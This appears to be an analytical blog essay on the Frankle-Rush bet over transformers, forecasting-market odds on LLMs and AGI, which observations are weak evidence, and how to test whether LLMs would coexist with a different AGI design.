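Two AI researchers, Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, have a public bet on whether the transformer will keep its lead. According to *Is attention all you need?*, a page on the play-money betting site Manifold, Frankle wins if a "Transformer-like model" still has the best results on most benchmarked language tasks on January 1, 2027, and Rush wins otherwise.

With less than four weeks left, Frankle looks almost certain to win. The leading companies don't publish their full designs, but nothing suggests that their best models are outside the transformer family. The forecasts differed more than the situation seemed to justify. Frankle's side stood at 64% on Manifold in April 2026, while 19 forecasters on Metaculus had already put a similar question from 2024 at 98% in October 2025. The wording doesn't explain the higher probability on Metaculus, because "transformer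 models" is if anything a stricter condition than "transformer-like". Forecasts with few participants are often this noisy.

Frankle's victory would be weak evidence about the future of LLMs, because a network's design is separate from how it learns. If a recurrent network trained on text had taken the lead, Rush would have won and the best systems would still have been LLMs. V-JEPA 2 is a transformer but not a language model, so LeCun could be right about JEPA while transformers kept their lead. The term "transformer-like" is also loose and might well cover mixed designs such as Kimi Linear, and the bet doesn't cover robots or video.

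Holding the best results does not prove that a design is better, because a better one may never have been trained at full size. A trader on another Manifold question, *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*, bet on transformers partly because they thought laboratories were unlikely to pay for a very large training run on a new design. A trader who had bet against Frankle's side gave up the position for a similar reason, expecting researchers to turn from new network designs to better reinforcement learning.

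The closest forecasting question about AGI has the same limitation. In February 2026, traders on Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* put the chance at 44%. A model qualifies if it combines information from different tokens mainly through attention layers, including linear attention. Kimi Linear would count as a transformer, and so would a JEPA that reached AGI with its present network design. The chance that the first AGI will be an LLM could be higher or lower than 44%.

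### Observations that are weak evidence

An embarrassing mistake by an LLM is weak evidence that LLMs are a dead end, though people often post one as proof. A system that gives a billion answers a day and gets one in 10,000 wrong makes 100,000 mistakes a day, and some of them will be ridiculous. We would see such mistakes under any of the four outcomes. An error rate on tasks chosen beforehand is much more informative, especially if it stops falling from one model to the next.

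Money raised is also weak evidence. AMI Labs received a billion dollars to develop world models, but its investors don't have to think LeCun is probably right. If a company has a 5% chance of becoming worth 50 times what investors paid and is otherwise worthless, the average return is two and a half times the investment. LLM developers raise large sums too, so funding mostly shows that investors see a chance of large profits in several approaches.

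Benchmark scores can mislead when they are reported without costs and test conditions. At a medium reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% on ARC-AGI-3 at a cost of $48,090 with the standard software, and 98.4% at a cost of $19,285 with software that preserves its reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tripled its score when OpenAI turned on two settings, one that keeps earlier reasoning and one that condenses long conversations. If a rival design scored twice as high as an LLM, the LLM's settings might therefore explain the difference.

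Product names are the weakest evidence, because a company can call an LLM with tools an AGI or sell a video generator as a world model. A new product's training data, training objective and role are a much better guide to whether it replaces LLMs.

### What stands in for coexistence now

Nobody can confirm that LLMs will persist alongside AGI until AGI exists, because the claim is about what people will keep using once they have it. Even if present LLMs already count as AGI, as some people think, their use today doesn't show whether LLMs would survive alongside an AGI with a different design.

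For now, the best substitute for direct evidence is what happens to weaker LLMs after a stronger one appears. Cheap models process most of the text on OpenRouter, which fits coexistence, but customers of provider-hosted models soon move to newer versions, which counts against it. Tracking the same customers for six months after each major release would be a more useful test. Analysts would have to count both requests and spending, and separate small models from old ones, since a company may keep buying small models but replace each one every year.

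The price of the stronger model matters most in such a test. If customers kept using small models even when a stronger one cost nearly as little, those models would have some other advantage, such as speed, privacy or easier testing, and might remain in use beside a general system. If customers switched as soon as the price gap closed, coexistence would depend on general systems remaining expensive.

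Even a good result would only show that LLMs can stay in use alongside better LLMs. Factories may offer a closer comparison if world models take over control of their robots. The factories could then use the same system for office work or keep a separate language model, and their choice would be early evidence about whether LLMs can coexist with a different design.
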